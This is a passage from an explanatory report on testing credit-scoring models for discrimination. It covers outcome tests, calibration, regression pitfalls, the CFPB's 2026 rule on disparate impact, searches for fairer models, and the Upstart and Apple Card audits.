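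Their test goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a lender sets interest rates that correctly reflect each borrower's risk, loans to every group should earn about the same return, even if one group defaults more often. If loans to one group earn more, the lender has charged its members too much for their risk. The researchers added up the payments for each group, weighted by the estimated probabilities of race and gender, and calculated the annual return on the money lent.

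| Group | Annual return | Average interest rate (APR) | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | 7.7% | 20.2% | 13.4% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% | 19.1% to 20.3% | 10.6% to 12.4% |
| Women | 9.1% | 19.6% | 10.5% |
| Men | 8.3% | 19.7% | 11.8% |

Women paid almost the same interest rate as men although they defaulted less often, so they were overcharged relative to their risk. Black borrowers paid 0.8 percentage points more than white borrowers, who paid 19.4% on average. The extra interest did not make up for Black borrowers' higher default rate, so by Becker's test they got a relatively good deal, although a comparison of interest rates alone would suggest that the platform disadvantaged them.

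The researchers checked several other possible explanations for unequal returns. A cautious lender might want a higher return on riskier loans. This platform did, but its return targets were among the highest for black and male borrowers, so caution should have produced the opposite pattern. Some groups might be better at shopping around and accept only good offers. The researchers used a second set of 125,345 applications to estimate what would have happened if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, and the gaps remained.

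The most likely cause is miscalibration. The audit's biggest gap is in testing for this, because the platform withheld the risk score it used. Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same information, without race or gender. It was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but clearly underestimated the default risk of black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. They found the same pattern in the platform's own decisions. Among people who paid the same interest rate, black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. Since the interest rate should rise with the platform's estimate of risk, this is fairly good indirect evidence that its score was miscalibrated in the same way.

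When the researchers added race and gender to their model, the miscalibration disappeared, but the AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, well within the margin of error. An ordinary validation report, with one ranking figure for all borrowers, would not have shown the problem.

The correction would not help every group that discrimination law protects. Coots and colleagues estimate that the corrected model would raise approval rates by 1.5 percentage points for women but lower them by 3 points for black applicants, whose average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points. The correction would also be illegal in the United States, where lenders may not use race or gender to set loan terms.

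The audit tests prices but not refusals. If the platform had turned away black applicants at random and charged the rest correctly, the returns would not have revealed the discrimination. The audit also covers only one company and relies on estimated race and gender. The loans ran from 2019 into 2022, so pandemic relief payments may have helped some groups repay more than others. Still, the test is practical for regulators because it needs only payment records and a way to identify groups. They could run it on many lenders without seeing their formulas.

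### Older evidence on race and noisy scores

Other researchers have found similar patterns in credit scores. In 2007, the Federal Reserve Board found that black borrowers fell into arrears more often than their scores implied. This finding was less exposed to BISG errors because people had largely reported their own race to the Social Security Administration. Coots and colleagues cite newer work that points the same way for black borrowers, as well as a 2025 study by Liu and Liang, which found that scores overestimated risk for women among subprime borrowers.

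The Board's staff also tested whether facts in the credit file stood in for race. They built their own scoring model and refitted it so that no fact could earn points merely because it was more common in one racial group. The scores hardly changed, and the staff concluded that the facts did not serve as substitutes for race, ethnicity or sex. This is compatible with the finding on arrears, because a score can use only facts that really predict default and still miss something that differs between groups, such as whether relatives can help after a job loss.

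A score can also be correct on average for a group yet predict poorly which of its members will default. Blattner and Nelson, in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), found that credit scores are noisier for minority borrowers, meaning they are worse at separating good payers from defaulters. They traced most of the noise to thin credit files rather than to the scoring models, and estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approvals.

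Noise in credit scores can hurt good payers. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, half with a 4% risk of default and half with a 16% risk. In the first group, the files are detailed enough for the score to tell the two halves apart. In the second, the files are so thin that everyone gets the same prediction, 10%. Both sets of predictions are perfectly calibrated, but a lender that accepts risks of up to 8% will approve half of the first group and nobody in the second. It will therefore refuse 480 low-risk people in the second group who would have repaid. If it accepted risks of up to 12%, it would approve everyone in that group, including the 500 riskier people it would have refused if their files had been detailed. Some of them would then have loans they can't repay.

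In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) measured a related gap between neighbourhoods. They built two scoring models from a national sample of Equifax credit files, which record people's addresses but not their race. With one cut-off for everyone, good payers in low- and moderate-income areas were about 6 percentage points less likely to be classed as creditworthy than good payers elsewhere. A lower cut-off for those areas greatly reduced the gap, but more people who went on to default would have got loans. Combining the lower cut-off with a more accurate model reduced that trade-off. Better data would address the cause more directly, because a lower cut-off doesn't help lenders tell reliable applicants in those areas from the rest.

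### When regression tests mislead

Testers who have prices but no repayment records often use regression to estimate how much prices or approval rates differ between groups after allowing for income, existing debts and other legitimate factors. They report a gap if that difference is large compared with its standard error.

The result depends heavily on which facts the tester controls for. If the tester controls for too few, a difference in risk may look like discrimination, but controlling for too many hides real problems. As Coots and colleagues note, a model that does not use race sets its prices entirely from other facts. A tester who controls for all of those facts will find that race has no effect, even if the model badly misjudges the risk of one group.

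Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, argue that the usual standard errors are wrong too. The textbook formula treats whatever the regression fails to explain as random noise. But a pricing algorithm normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same facts. What remains unexplained is the mismatch between the algorithm and the tester's simpler equation, and it can be much larger for some kinds of applicant than for others. For a regression with a single explanatory fact x and unexplained remainders r, the two formulas are:

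usual: standard error² = (average of r²) / Σ(x − x̄)²

corrected: standard error² = Σ[(x − x̄)² × r²] / [Σ(x − x̄)²]²

Suppose a tester compares the prices charged to 900 white and 100 minority applicants. The unexplained remainders are typically 10 dollars for white applicants and 100 dollars for minority applicants. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 3.50 dollars for the gap, and the corrected one gives 10 dollars. A gap of 15 dollars is more than four standard errors by the usual formula, which would look like overwhelming evidence. By the corrected formula, it is only 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance. If the minority applicants had the small remainders instead, the usual formula would make the tester miss real gaps.

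Huang and Hooker tried their method on quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual standard errors were off by a factor of up to 2.6, with some too large and others too small. The correction mattered most in a test of whether a fact such as the postcode stands in for race, which compares the weight of that fact before and after race is added to the regression. The usual method treats the two weights as if they came from unrelated studies, which overstates the uncertainty. It flagged none of the 34 insurers, but with the corrected formula the shift was statistically significant for all 34 and large enough to matter for 16.

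The data cover insurers and postcodes rather than lenders and people, so the results are not evidence about credit scores. The statistical point still applies to any fixed formula, though some parts of it are newer than others. The corrected standard error for a single regression is the same as the "robust" standard error that many economists already use for other reasons, so their older studies may not need much revision. The correction for comparing two regressions is more likely to change a study's conclusion.

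The same paper criticises treating a failure to find a gap as proof of fairness, since small samples can hide real gaps, as they do in calibration tests. With only 100 applicants of each sex, the invented lender's gap of 10 percentage points would be about 1.5 standard errors, too small for a conventional test to flag. Huang and Hooker would have the lender state a tolerable gap in advance, say 5 points, and show that its actual gap is smaller. A lender with too few applicants to show this would get the verdict "insufficient information" and would have to collect more data before it could advertise its score as fair.

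## When a gap is unlawful and when a fairer model must be sought

A gap between groups can be lawful even if it is large and far beyond what chance would produce. Under the American disparate impact test, a gap is unlawful only if the lender has no good business reason for the practice that causes it, or could have served the same purpose with a smaller gap. The second condition gives lenders a reason to look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that works about as well and treats groups less unequally. Since July 2026, the CFPB has held that the main federal law on credit discrimination does not include this test.

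### The disparate impact test in three steps

The test comes from employment law. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma for jobs people could do well without one. The requirement kept out far more black than white workers, and the Court held that this could be illegal even if the company had not intended it. In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board extended the idea to credit in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Under the later official commentary, a practice with unequal effects could be illegal unless it "meets a legitimate business need that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less unequal means. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, quotes this commentary in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

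The invented scorecard gives 20 points for an account at least five years old. In this example, one applicant in ten comes from a country whose emigrants mostly arrived recently. The lender approves 50% of these applicants and 65% of everyone else.

The claimant must first identify a practice and show that it causes the gap. If the lender removed the points for old accounts and lowered its cut-off to approve as many people as before, it would approve 59% of these applicants and 64% of the others. The points for old accounts therefore cause two thirds of the gap.

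The lender must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. It might show that removing those points lowers the score's AUC from 0.740 to 0.735. The loss is small, but the points help predict default.

The claimant can still win by showing that the lender could have met that need in a less unequal way. Points for rent paid on time, for example, might predict default equally well without favouring people who have been in the country for longer. But a claimant can rarely test such an idea without the lender's data. A bank examiner can ask the lender for the data, while a claimant usually has to sue first and ask the court to order disclosure.

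Disparate treatment involves no such weighing. A lender that subtracts 20 points from men's scores is liable even if men default more often and the lender has no hostility toward them. It also may not award points for a neutral fact, such as a magazine subscription, to favour women. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a statistical defence from the Los Angeles water and power department, which had required women to pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. Accurate statistics can justify a disparate impact but generally not disparate treatment. ECOA makes an exception for age, which lenders may use in a statistically sound scoring system as long as they do not count old age against an applicant.

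### Accurate statistics and a Finnish lender

In March 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal made a similar distinction in a case about a credit score. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, had refused credit to a man who wanted to buy building materials online. It had scored him by sex, first language, age and place of residence, using statistics on how often people in each group failed to pay. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The man had no payment defaults, and the lender would have accepted him if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

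Svea Ekonomi defended its method as statistically sound. The tribunal held that a lender's duty to assess creditworthiness means looking at the applicant's own finances and payment behaviour. The statistics described other people who shared his sex or language, so their accuracy was no defence. The tribunal found that the lender had discriminated directly, ordered it to stop and threatened a fine of 100,000 euros.

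Taken literally, this reasoning would rule out every credit score, even one based on missed payments, since all of them judge people by how others with similar records behaved. But a missed payment is something the applicant did, and the law does not protect people from being judged on it. If Svea Ekonomi had scored only payment records and men had still scored lower, the issue would have been indirect discrimination. The lender could have used its statistics to argue that the score was an appropriate and necessary way to limit defaults.

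In the United States, the points for sex would also have been illegal. ECOA does not list language or place of residence, so a claimant would have had to show that the lender used them as proxies for race or national origin, or that using them had a disparate impact.

The Finnish decision binds only the lender in that case. Since 20 November 2026, the European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive has required member states to forbid discrimination in consumer credit conditions on grounds including sex, language and age. It allows different conditions if a lender can justify them by "objective criteria", so lenders may try the statistical defence again, at least for age and language. A separate EU directive on the equal treatment of men and women makes that defence harder to use for differences based on sex.

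### The federal rule of April 2026

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the disparate impact test from Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) contains the new text and the reasons for it. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for an "effects test", an older name for the disparate impact test. The CFPB also deleted a comment warning lenders that claimants could challenge neutral factors in credit scoring systems because of their effects. Lenders remain liable if they design or apply neutral criteria as proxies intended to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

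The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA lacks the wording the Supreme Court relied on in 2015, when it held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. That Act, which covers home loans as well as sales and rentals, forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Court read this phrase as describing a result rather than a motive. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The Federal Reserve Board relied only on reports by congressional committees when it read a disparate impact test into ECOA, and the CFPB thinks these reports cannot make up for the missing wording.

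The CFPB also fears that the test pushes lenders to adjust their policies by race, which would defeat the purpose of ECOA and might be unconstitutional. It expects the rule to lower lenders' compliance costs but has no data showing by how much, according to GAO's *Report Under 5 U.S.C. § 801(a)(2)(A) on a Major Rule*.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Opponents note that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in Griggs, three years before Congress put those words into ECOA. The CFPB answers that the Court also used "because of" in that ruling, with no apparent difference in meaning. Opponents also cite ECOA's section on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. This suggests that a violation can be unintentional, but the CFPB reads the section as referring to degrees of intent, such as knowing or purposeful violations.

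The Fair Housing Act is a harder problem for the CFPB than these arguments are. Its section on home loans forbids discrimination "because of" race and, like ECOA, does not mention effects, yet the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under it. The CFPB replies that the Court gave little explanation, and that an exemption for property appraisers in the same section would be pointless if such claims did not exist. ECOA's exemptions, such as the one for age, permit only what would otherwise be disparate treatment. That difference between the two laws is real, but it is weak evidence that Congress wanted the disparate impact test for home loans and not for car loans.

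Earlier rulings do not settle whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two more have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the two findings on other grounds. The CFPB is right that none of the four courts analysed the statute's wording closely. But the CFPB's own reading does not bind the courts either, because federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law since 2024.

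### Two lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two consultancies that test lending models sued the CFPB in Washington on 27 May. Besides the arguments about the text, their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges how the CFPB made the rule. The public had 32 days to comment, including Thanksgiving, and the plaintiffs argue that the cost-benefit analysis rests on speculation. They also contend that the acting director, Russell Vought, had no lawful authority to issue the rule.

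The second lawsuit followed on 29 October in the federal court in Massachusetts. According to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, the plaintiffs are the civil rights organisation National Urban League and an association of community development groups. They also challenge two other parts of the rule, which restrict special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December. The first group of plaintiffs did not ask for temporary relief, and the rule remains in force.

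If the plaintiffs win only on procedure, the old regulation will return, but the courts will still have to decide whether ECOA itself allows disparate impact claims. A refused applicant can already raise that question by suing a lender. The lender may have another defence, since ECOA protects those who act in good faith in conformity with an official regulation, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. It is debatable whether merely leaving a gap uncorrected counts as acting "in conformity" with a regulation.

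### Home loans and state law

Applicants for home loans can still rely on the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, other loans secured on a home, and home improvement loans. In January, HUD proposed repealing its regulation on disparate impact, but the Supreme Court based its 2015 ruling allowing such claims on the Act itself, so private claims would survive the repeal. A bank that uses the same score for mortgages and credit cards therefore faces a clear federal disparate impact rule for the mortgages and a disputed one for the cards. The Act does not cover discrimination by age or marital status, so young people who lose points for a short credit history cannot use it to bring an age claim.

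For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, whether a gap is unlawful depends largely on where the applicant lives. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break state law, and states have obtained settlements from lenders. State courts do not have to follow the CFPB's reading of ECOA when interpreting their own state's law.

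State rules are also being challenged. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate impact rule, arguing that the rule forces lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A ruling in the association's favour would probably encourage similar lawsuits elsewhere.

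A national lender that uses a single model for all its customers still has a legal reason to test it for accidental bias, despite the new federal rule. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reported that banks would no longer be legally required to test their AI algorithms for such bias once the rule took effect, but this overstates the change for home loans and for states with their own tests.

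### How lenders look for a fairer model

A lender can look for alternatives before anyone sues. Most of the practitioners who discussed their methods with Black and colleagues relied on drop-one analysis. The lender removes one input, refits the model and measures both its accuracy and the gap. It then puts the input back and removes the next. For the applicants in the example above, the results might look like this:

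| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All three inputs | 0.740 | 0.77 |
| Without missed payments | 0.660 | 0.85 |
| Without share of credit limit in use | 0.715 | 0.75 |
| Without age of oldest account | 0.735 | 0.92 |

A lender that tolerates a 1% loss of AUC, or about 0.007, would adopt the last model, while one that tolerates no loss would keep the original and could tell an examiner that it had searched for a fairer model and found none.

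Drop-one analysis suits small models. In a model with 300 overlapping inputs, removing one changes little because others carry much the same information. The method also misses improvements that need two changes at once, or that come from giving an input less weight instead of removing it. One engineer told Black and colleagues that drop-one analysis is an "old school method" that no longer works.

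A few lenders search much more widely, training thousands of candidate models with different inputs or technical settings, such as the number of decision trees. They measure each candidate's accuracy and the gap it produces, and discard those that are much less accurate than the original, typically by more than 1% or 2%. They then choose the remaining model with the smallest gap. This can work because models with almost the same overall accuracy often disagree about individuals, especially those near the cut-off. For example, two models that each make 200 mistakes in 1,000 decisions may not make them about the same 200 people.

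### How much a search can find

Some gaps cannot be closed without losing accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, equal approval rates would require at least 50 wrong decisions even with a perfect score, so the lender could decide correctly for at most 97.5% of applicants. It decided correctly for only 72%, so in theory it has ample room to become both more accurate and less unequal, although the credit files may not contain the information it would need.

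The number of possible models is a more serious obstacle. A lender with 20 candidate inputs can choose from about a million combinations, and one with 40 can choose from about a trillion, even before varying the model's settings. Nobody can try them all, so a failed search shows only that the lender found nothing better with the method and budget it used. A court or regulator can reasonably ask how thoroughly the lender searched, but it cannot reasonably ask for proof that no fairer model exists.

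A wide search can also produce apparent improvements that are due to chance. Suppose 1,000 candidate models all have a true adverse impact ratio of 0.80, and chance typically shifts each measured ratio by 0.02. If these errors were independent, the best model would appear to have a ratio of about 0.865, but its ratio on new applicants would be about 0.80. Models tested on the same people share some of their errors, which makes the false improvement smaller, but the lender still needs to check the best model on a fresh sample.

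Changing a model to help one group, such as black applicants, can widen the gap for another, such as women or older people. Black and colleagues found that lenders mostly test for race and sex, although ECOA protects several other characteristics. A lender searching for a fairer model could therefore widen a gap that nobody measures.

### Whether a lender may use race to narrow a racial gap

To compare candidate models, a lender has to know or estimate applicants' race. Some lawyers and regulators regard choosing a model for its racial results as a form of disparate treatment. They can cite a 2009 Supreme Court ruling against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did much better than black candidates. The Court held that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who passed.

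A search for a fairer model differs from that case, in which New Haven took a chance of promotion from particular people after they had earned it. A lender that compares models before using any of them applies one formula to everyone, without race as an input, and no applicant has a prior right to a formula the lender rejected. This argument is strongest when the lender uses race only to compare finished models. It is weaker for methods that use race data in training and adjust the weights to shrink the gap, even if the finished model does not use race. No court appears to have decided the question for a credit score.

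Black and colleagues disagree with the industry's view that protected data must stay out of model development altogether, but they found that this view strongly influences what lenders do. Many firms keep data on race away from the people who build their models and have a separate team run the bias tests. At one firm, the builders learned only that they had to change the model and did not see the results that would have shown them how. Another firm gave its builders a tool that estimates bias but limited how often they could use it because, a lawyer there explained, after 150 runs they could in effect have worked out the demographic data from the results.

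The CFPB's new rule adds to the uncertainty because it bans proxies meant to advantage people as well as those meant to disadvantage them. A critic could argue that a lender breaks the rule if it chooses a different set of inputs because they will help black applicants. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance, but it declined to add this to the regulation. A lender that finds a fairer model may now face legal risk under federal law if it adopts the model and under state law if it does not.

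### The dispute over tolerable accuracy loss

Everyone Black and colleagues interviewed at a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated team for this work. Teams typically sort models by risk and review each input, sometimes with lists of green, yellow and red variables. They reserve full disparate impact testing for the riskiest models, such as those that decide who gets a loan and at what price. Practice otherwise varies widely. One lender regarded a gap as justified if its model's predicted default rates for each group matched past experience. Another saw little value in statistical tests of ordinary models built from credit data, partly because it was not sure what it would change in response to the results.

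The most frequent dispute was over how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. One interviewee described model builders who had a model with a KS of 0.50 and refused to consider an alternative with 0.49. Another had heard that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. The interviewees found this inconsistent, because lenders often let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. If a loss of accuracy is too small to matter for the bank's safety, it is hard to argue that avoiding it is a business necessity when accepting it would narrow a gap. The model builders also have a point, because even a small loss of accuracy costs a large lender money every year, and the old commentary required an alternative to serve the lender's need "as well" as the original model.

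Regulators never set a figure. Some interviewees wanted one, but others had used the freedom to try more effective methods. In most firms the business side made the final decision and could reject the fair lending team's advice and accept the legal risk. The online lender Upstart and its outside monitor also failed to agree on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose.

### Why examinations mattered more than lawsuits

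Interviewees at lenders worried more about examinations by regulators than about lawsuits. One lawyer explained that "we go through fair lending exams all the time". Examiners come whether or not anyone has complained, whereas a refused applicant usually doesn't know how the lender treated other people. Examiners also expected lenders to document their searches for alternatives.

This pressure had limits. One engineer said that many institutions mainly wanted "a credible performance" of a search to satisfy the regulator. The study leaves out small lenders and state regulators, and compliance staff have reasons to describe their employers' efforts favourably. But the finding on examinations is plausible partly because it is unflattering. Several interviewees admitted that their firms would not do the work without examinations.

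The change in federal supervision may therefore matter more than the change in what applicants can claim in court. Before it amended Regulation B, the CFPB announced in a memo that it would not carry out bias assessments "based solely on statistical evidence". Black and colleagues note that this essentially ended its reviews for disparate impact without any change to the law. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission, which oversees many non-bank lenders, has also stopped enforcing disparate impact. State examiners can take over some of this work, but only where state law gives them a test to apply.

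Some evidence suggests that lenders are already responding. In their May 2026 complaint, the two consultancies in the Washington lawsuit said they had lost work because lenders wanted less bias testing or none at all. They had to show some harm to sue, so their account is not neutral, but it is consistent with what the interviews would suggest.

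## Who may inspect a scoring system from outside

American lenders test their models for bias largely because examiners ask them to. These examinations are one form of audit, which is a review of a scoring system by someone who neither built nor runs it. Researchers, journalists and hired experts also audit scores, usually with much less access than a regulator has. The value of a clean result depends on what the auditor could see.

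### Four levels of access

| Access | What it can prove | What it cannot prove | Who usually pays and chooses the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published outcomes | Gaps in approvals, prices or default rates | Which part of the model causes a gap | Researchers and their funders |
| Test queries | That changing one fact changes the result | How well the score predicts default, or how it treats real applicants overall | Researchers and their funders |
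| The model with its data | Accuracy and gaps among past applicants, and that a fairer model exists if a search finds one | That the lender uses this model and always follows it | The lender, by contract |
| On-site examination with power to compel documents | What the lender did, and often what its staff knew | Anything the examiner does not look for | A public authority, often funded by industry fees |

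Anyone can repeat an analysis of published outcomes, as rival firms did with the mortgage scores that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released. But the operator usually decides what to publish, and outsiders cannot tell from a gap in the figures what caused it.

Auditors can use test queries to find out what causes a score. If they can submit invented applicants to a simple scorecard and see the exact scores, they need very few queries. The invented scorecard with three facts allows 18 combinations, but because the points add up, six queries recover the whole table: one applicant with the lowest value on every line, and one for each of the five ranges that earn points. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one fact may depend on the others, so with 20 yes-or-no inputs an auditor might have to try more than a million combinations. Many lenders also return only a yes or a no, and identity checks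 stop most invented applicants.

An auditor who has the model can run every past applicant through it. Comparing the results with the recorded decisions would also expose a lender that had handed over a different version from the one it used. The records may still be misleading, because they leave out people the lender's advertising never reached.

Examiners with legal powers can demand emails, policies and internal test results, so they can look for intent. But they usually keep their findings confidential, so the public has to trust that they asked the right questions.

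A lender that hires its own auditor can limit the questions, keep unwelcome findings private and hire someone else next time. It has much less influence over a public examiner, although American banks have some choice of regulator through their choice of a state or federal charter. Researchers with their own funding are independent but rarely see a model. Even Coots and colleagues did not get the lending platform's risk score.

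### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's online platform uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans, based partly on unusual data such as an applicant's education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of historically black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions paid more than otherwise similar applicants. The group did not have Upstart's model, and Upstart disputed the result.

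The group and a civil rights organisation, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), then signed an agreement with Upstart for an independent audit. Under its terms, Upstart had to hire the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, which would choose the tests after consulting all three parties. Upstart was therefore the auditor's client and presumably paid it, but Upstart's critics had agreed to the choice of firm. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund also announced regular public reports over two years, but the audit took more than three.

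The CFPB, a federal regulator, had secured similar information in 2020 by requiring Upstart to notify it of significant model changes, supply documentation, and test for adverse impact and accuracy by group. Those results went to the regulator, whereas the audit was also meant to inform the public.

Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and used graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the incomes for minority-serving colleges, which it defined as those where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. For example, graduates of these colleges might earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is then 10% above the average for its kind, so the model treats it like a college of the other kind whose graduates earn $55,000.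 The adjustment removes the average difference between the two kinds of college, but it does so by taking students' race into account.

According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the auditor checked whether any input predicted risk only or mainly because it revealed a protected characteristic. It found no input likely to do this for race, national origin or sex. Some inputs revealed whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the auditor found no evidence that they predicted risk mainly for this reason.

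The auditor tested the inputs one at a time, but a machine-learning model can combine them, much as BISG combines a surname and an address. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) and the other parties therefore acknowledged that the tests could not rule out proxies.

Relman Colfax's audit found a gap in approvals between black and white applicants that was statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. One of its criteria was an adverse impact ratio below 0.90, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The comparison did not control for income, debts or other legitimate factors, so Relman Colfax treated the gap as a reason to look for a fairer model, not as a violation. Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge" rooted in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

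Interest rates also differed somewhat for black, Hispanic and female applicants, but by less than the audit's thresholds. The Student Borrower Protection Center's announcement of the final report, *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024), reported this as a finding of no pricing disparities, which is a stronger claim than the auditor made.

The auditor varied the model's settings and combinations of inputs and found an alternative that would probably have narrowed the approval gap and still met Upstart's needs. It did not check whether this alternative would have predicted risk less accurately for some groups. According to Relman Colfax's account of the case, Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. The auditor therefore recommended that Upstart apply the search method to future versions instead of adopting that alternative.

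### How much worse a fairer model may be

Upstart and the auditor never agreed on how accurate a fairer model must be before Upstart should have to adopt it. AUC can illustrate the dispute, although Upstart used its own measure of how accurately it predicts loan cash flows.

Suppose the current model has an AUC of 0.740, but another sample of borrowers could easily have given a figure anywhere from 0.730 to 0.750. The auditor would accept a fairer model with an AUC of 0.734 because that is within the current model's range, which the auditor called the "uncertainty interval".

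Upstart compares the two models directly, on the same borrowers. An unlucky sample therefore lowers both accuracy figures, and the difference between them is more certain than either figure alone. If the plausible range for that difference is 0.004 to 0.008, the fairer model is almost certainly less accurate, and Upstart would reject it.

Upstart's method is the better way to test whether one model is less accurate than the other, but a difference it establishes may still be too small to matter. Relman Colfax found that a fairer model would be practically indistinguishable from the existing one at predicting default alone. Accuracy fell when the model also had to predict early repayment. Upstart argued that even small losses of accuracy matter to its business because the lenders and investors who fund its loans are highly sensitive to them.

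Under the auditor's method, whether a model passes can depend on how many loans are tested. If the uncertainty interval reflects sampling variation, testing four times as many loans would halve the interval to 0.735–0.745, and the fairer model would then fail although neither model had changed. The auditor could avoid this problem by fixing a tolerance in advance, based on what a loss of accuracy would cost the lender.

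Relman Colfax conceded that a court might require a fairer model to be just as accurate as the existing one. It also thought a court or regulator might accept a larger loss of accuracy than it had proposed. It was mainly concerned that a lender insisting on equal accuracy would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, because the lender has already tuned its existing model for accuracy. Even elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its stricter approach can still reduce gaps substantially, but Relman Colfax did not verify this.

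Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It agreed to test before every model update and to search for alternatives whenever a group's adverse impact ratio falls below 0.90. Citing costs, it planned to use its newest search technique for such gaps only when the ratio falls below 0.80.

Relman Colfax, the auditor, could publish its disagreement with Upstart but could not order the company to change its model. Its final report gives neither the size of the approval gap nor the accuracy of the alternative model, so readers cannot judge how much the change would have affected accuracy. Protecting Upstart's confidential data also made the tests much slower than an internal or regulatory review. Relman Colfax suspects that many other companies would not have shared as much, and it recommends that governments give selected researchers secure access to lending data.

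### The Apple Card inquiry

New York's financial regulator did not need the lender's consent to examine the Apple Card. Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the card in August 2019, and Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Within days, the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

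For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers from the two companies and interviewed people who had complained. It also obtained data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied between the card's launch and the first complaints.

The Department used regression analysis and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. It also found no policy of giving women lower credit limits and concluded that Goldman Sachs had not broken fair lending law. The bank could explain every decision in the complaints the Department received, using factors such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments.

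Lenders assess each person's credit file, and spouses' files can differ greatly. In some of the complainants' marriages, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. Many of the complainants had assumed that spouses who share their finances must get the same terms.

The inquiry may have missed an effect of those differences. If husbands have mortgages in their own names more often than wives do, a model that rewards having a mortgage favours men. A regression that compares only people with the same mortgage history would not show this. The Department says it looked for disparate impact, but its report does not list the factors it controlled for or give approval rates and credit limits by sex. It also does not compare how well men and women with the same terms repaid. The Department's conclusion is credible evidence against the simple charge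 that the bank marked women down, but outsiders cannot check how far the inquiry looked beyond that charge.

With its access, the regulator did find an experiment that outsiders would probably have missed. Goldman Sachs had offered some applicants with little or no credit history a second assessment based on their past purchases of Apple devices and the payment methods they had on file with Apple. It ended the programme after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate. The Department found no violation in this programme either.

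The Department criticized how the bank treated customers who asked questions. A customer service agent could not explain the entrepreneur's result, and new cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms. The law required the bank to give reasons for refusing credit but not for granting a low limit. The Department thought the bank could have prevented much of the confusion by explaining its decisions to customers as it later did to the regulator. It attributed part of the problem to pressure to launch the card by a set date.

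Goldman Sachs dropped the waiting period in November 2019, and the Apple Card website now explains which data the bank uses. In June 2020 the companies introduced a programme that gives some refused applicants steps to follow, such as paying off overdue balances, and promises them a card if they succeed. More than 70,000 people had joined by the time of the report, and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

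### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act will give supervisors new access to credit scores, but it does not generally require an outside audit. Its duties for high-risk systems, including credit scores, will apply from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

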